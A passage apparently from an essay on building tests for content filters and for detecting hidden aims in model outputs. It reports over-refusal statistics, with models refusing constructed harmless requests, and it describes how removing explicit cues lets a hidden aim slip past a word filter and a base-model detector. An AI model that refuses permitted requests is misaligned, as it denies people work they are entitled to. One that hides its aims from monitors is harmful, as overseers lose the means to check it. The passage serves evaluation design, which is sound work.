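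Removing cues can also make the hidden aim harder to identify. When Amram added an instruction not to mention the favourite animal, the first word filter removed 2% of the owl-loving answers instead of 48%. But the base model could no longer distinguish owl-loving answers from eagle-loving ones, as its AUC from 30 answers fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It could still distinguish owls from trains (0.80). The descriptions given to the base model changed too, so the ban may not be the only cause. A check of a lighthouse set should therefore include close alternatives, such as a harbour beacon, because readers might easily rule out a windmill and still miss the exact aim.

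### Should leaked items stay in the test?

A reasonable argument for keeping leaked items is that real users often type the obvious word, as the masked messages on Roblox showed, and a filter that misses an explicit request has failed. Discarding every leaked item also makes the test less like ordinary use, where most people don't choose their words to get past a filter.

Results on ordinary use and on a constructed test can differ, so neither can replace the other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured refusals on 100,000 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Beam refused 2.3% of them, compared with 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. But it complied less often than other models with constructed harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The WildChat sample also can't show how people word harmful requests, because its publishers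 had removed the toxic prompts.

Because a test set also needs explicit items, the designer has good reason to keep leaked ones, but not to mix them with the clean ones. The designer can label the leaked items and report their results separately. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) separates its results for 1,539 pairs of requests, giving one refusal rate for the requests a model should refuse and another for the matched requests it should answer, so that a gain in one group can't hide a loss in the other.

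Accidental leaks are usually too few for a precise score, though. If a filter caught 12 of 13 leaked sets, the 95% Wilson interval for its catch rate would be 67% to 99%. Each leaked item is more useful when paired with a word-free version. Replacing "lighthouse" with "granite tower" in a leaked question, for example, gives both cells in the top row of the two-by-two design. The designer can then write as many more pairs as the comparison requires.
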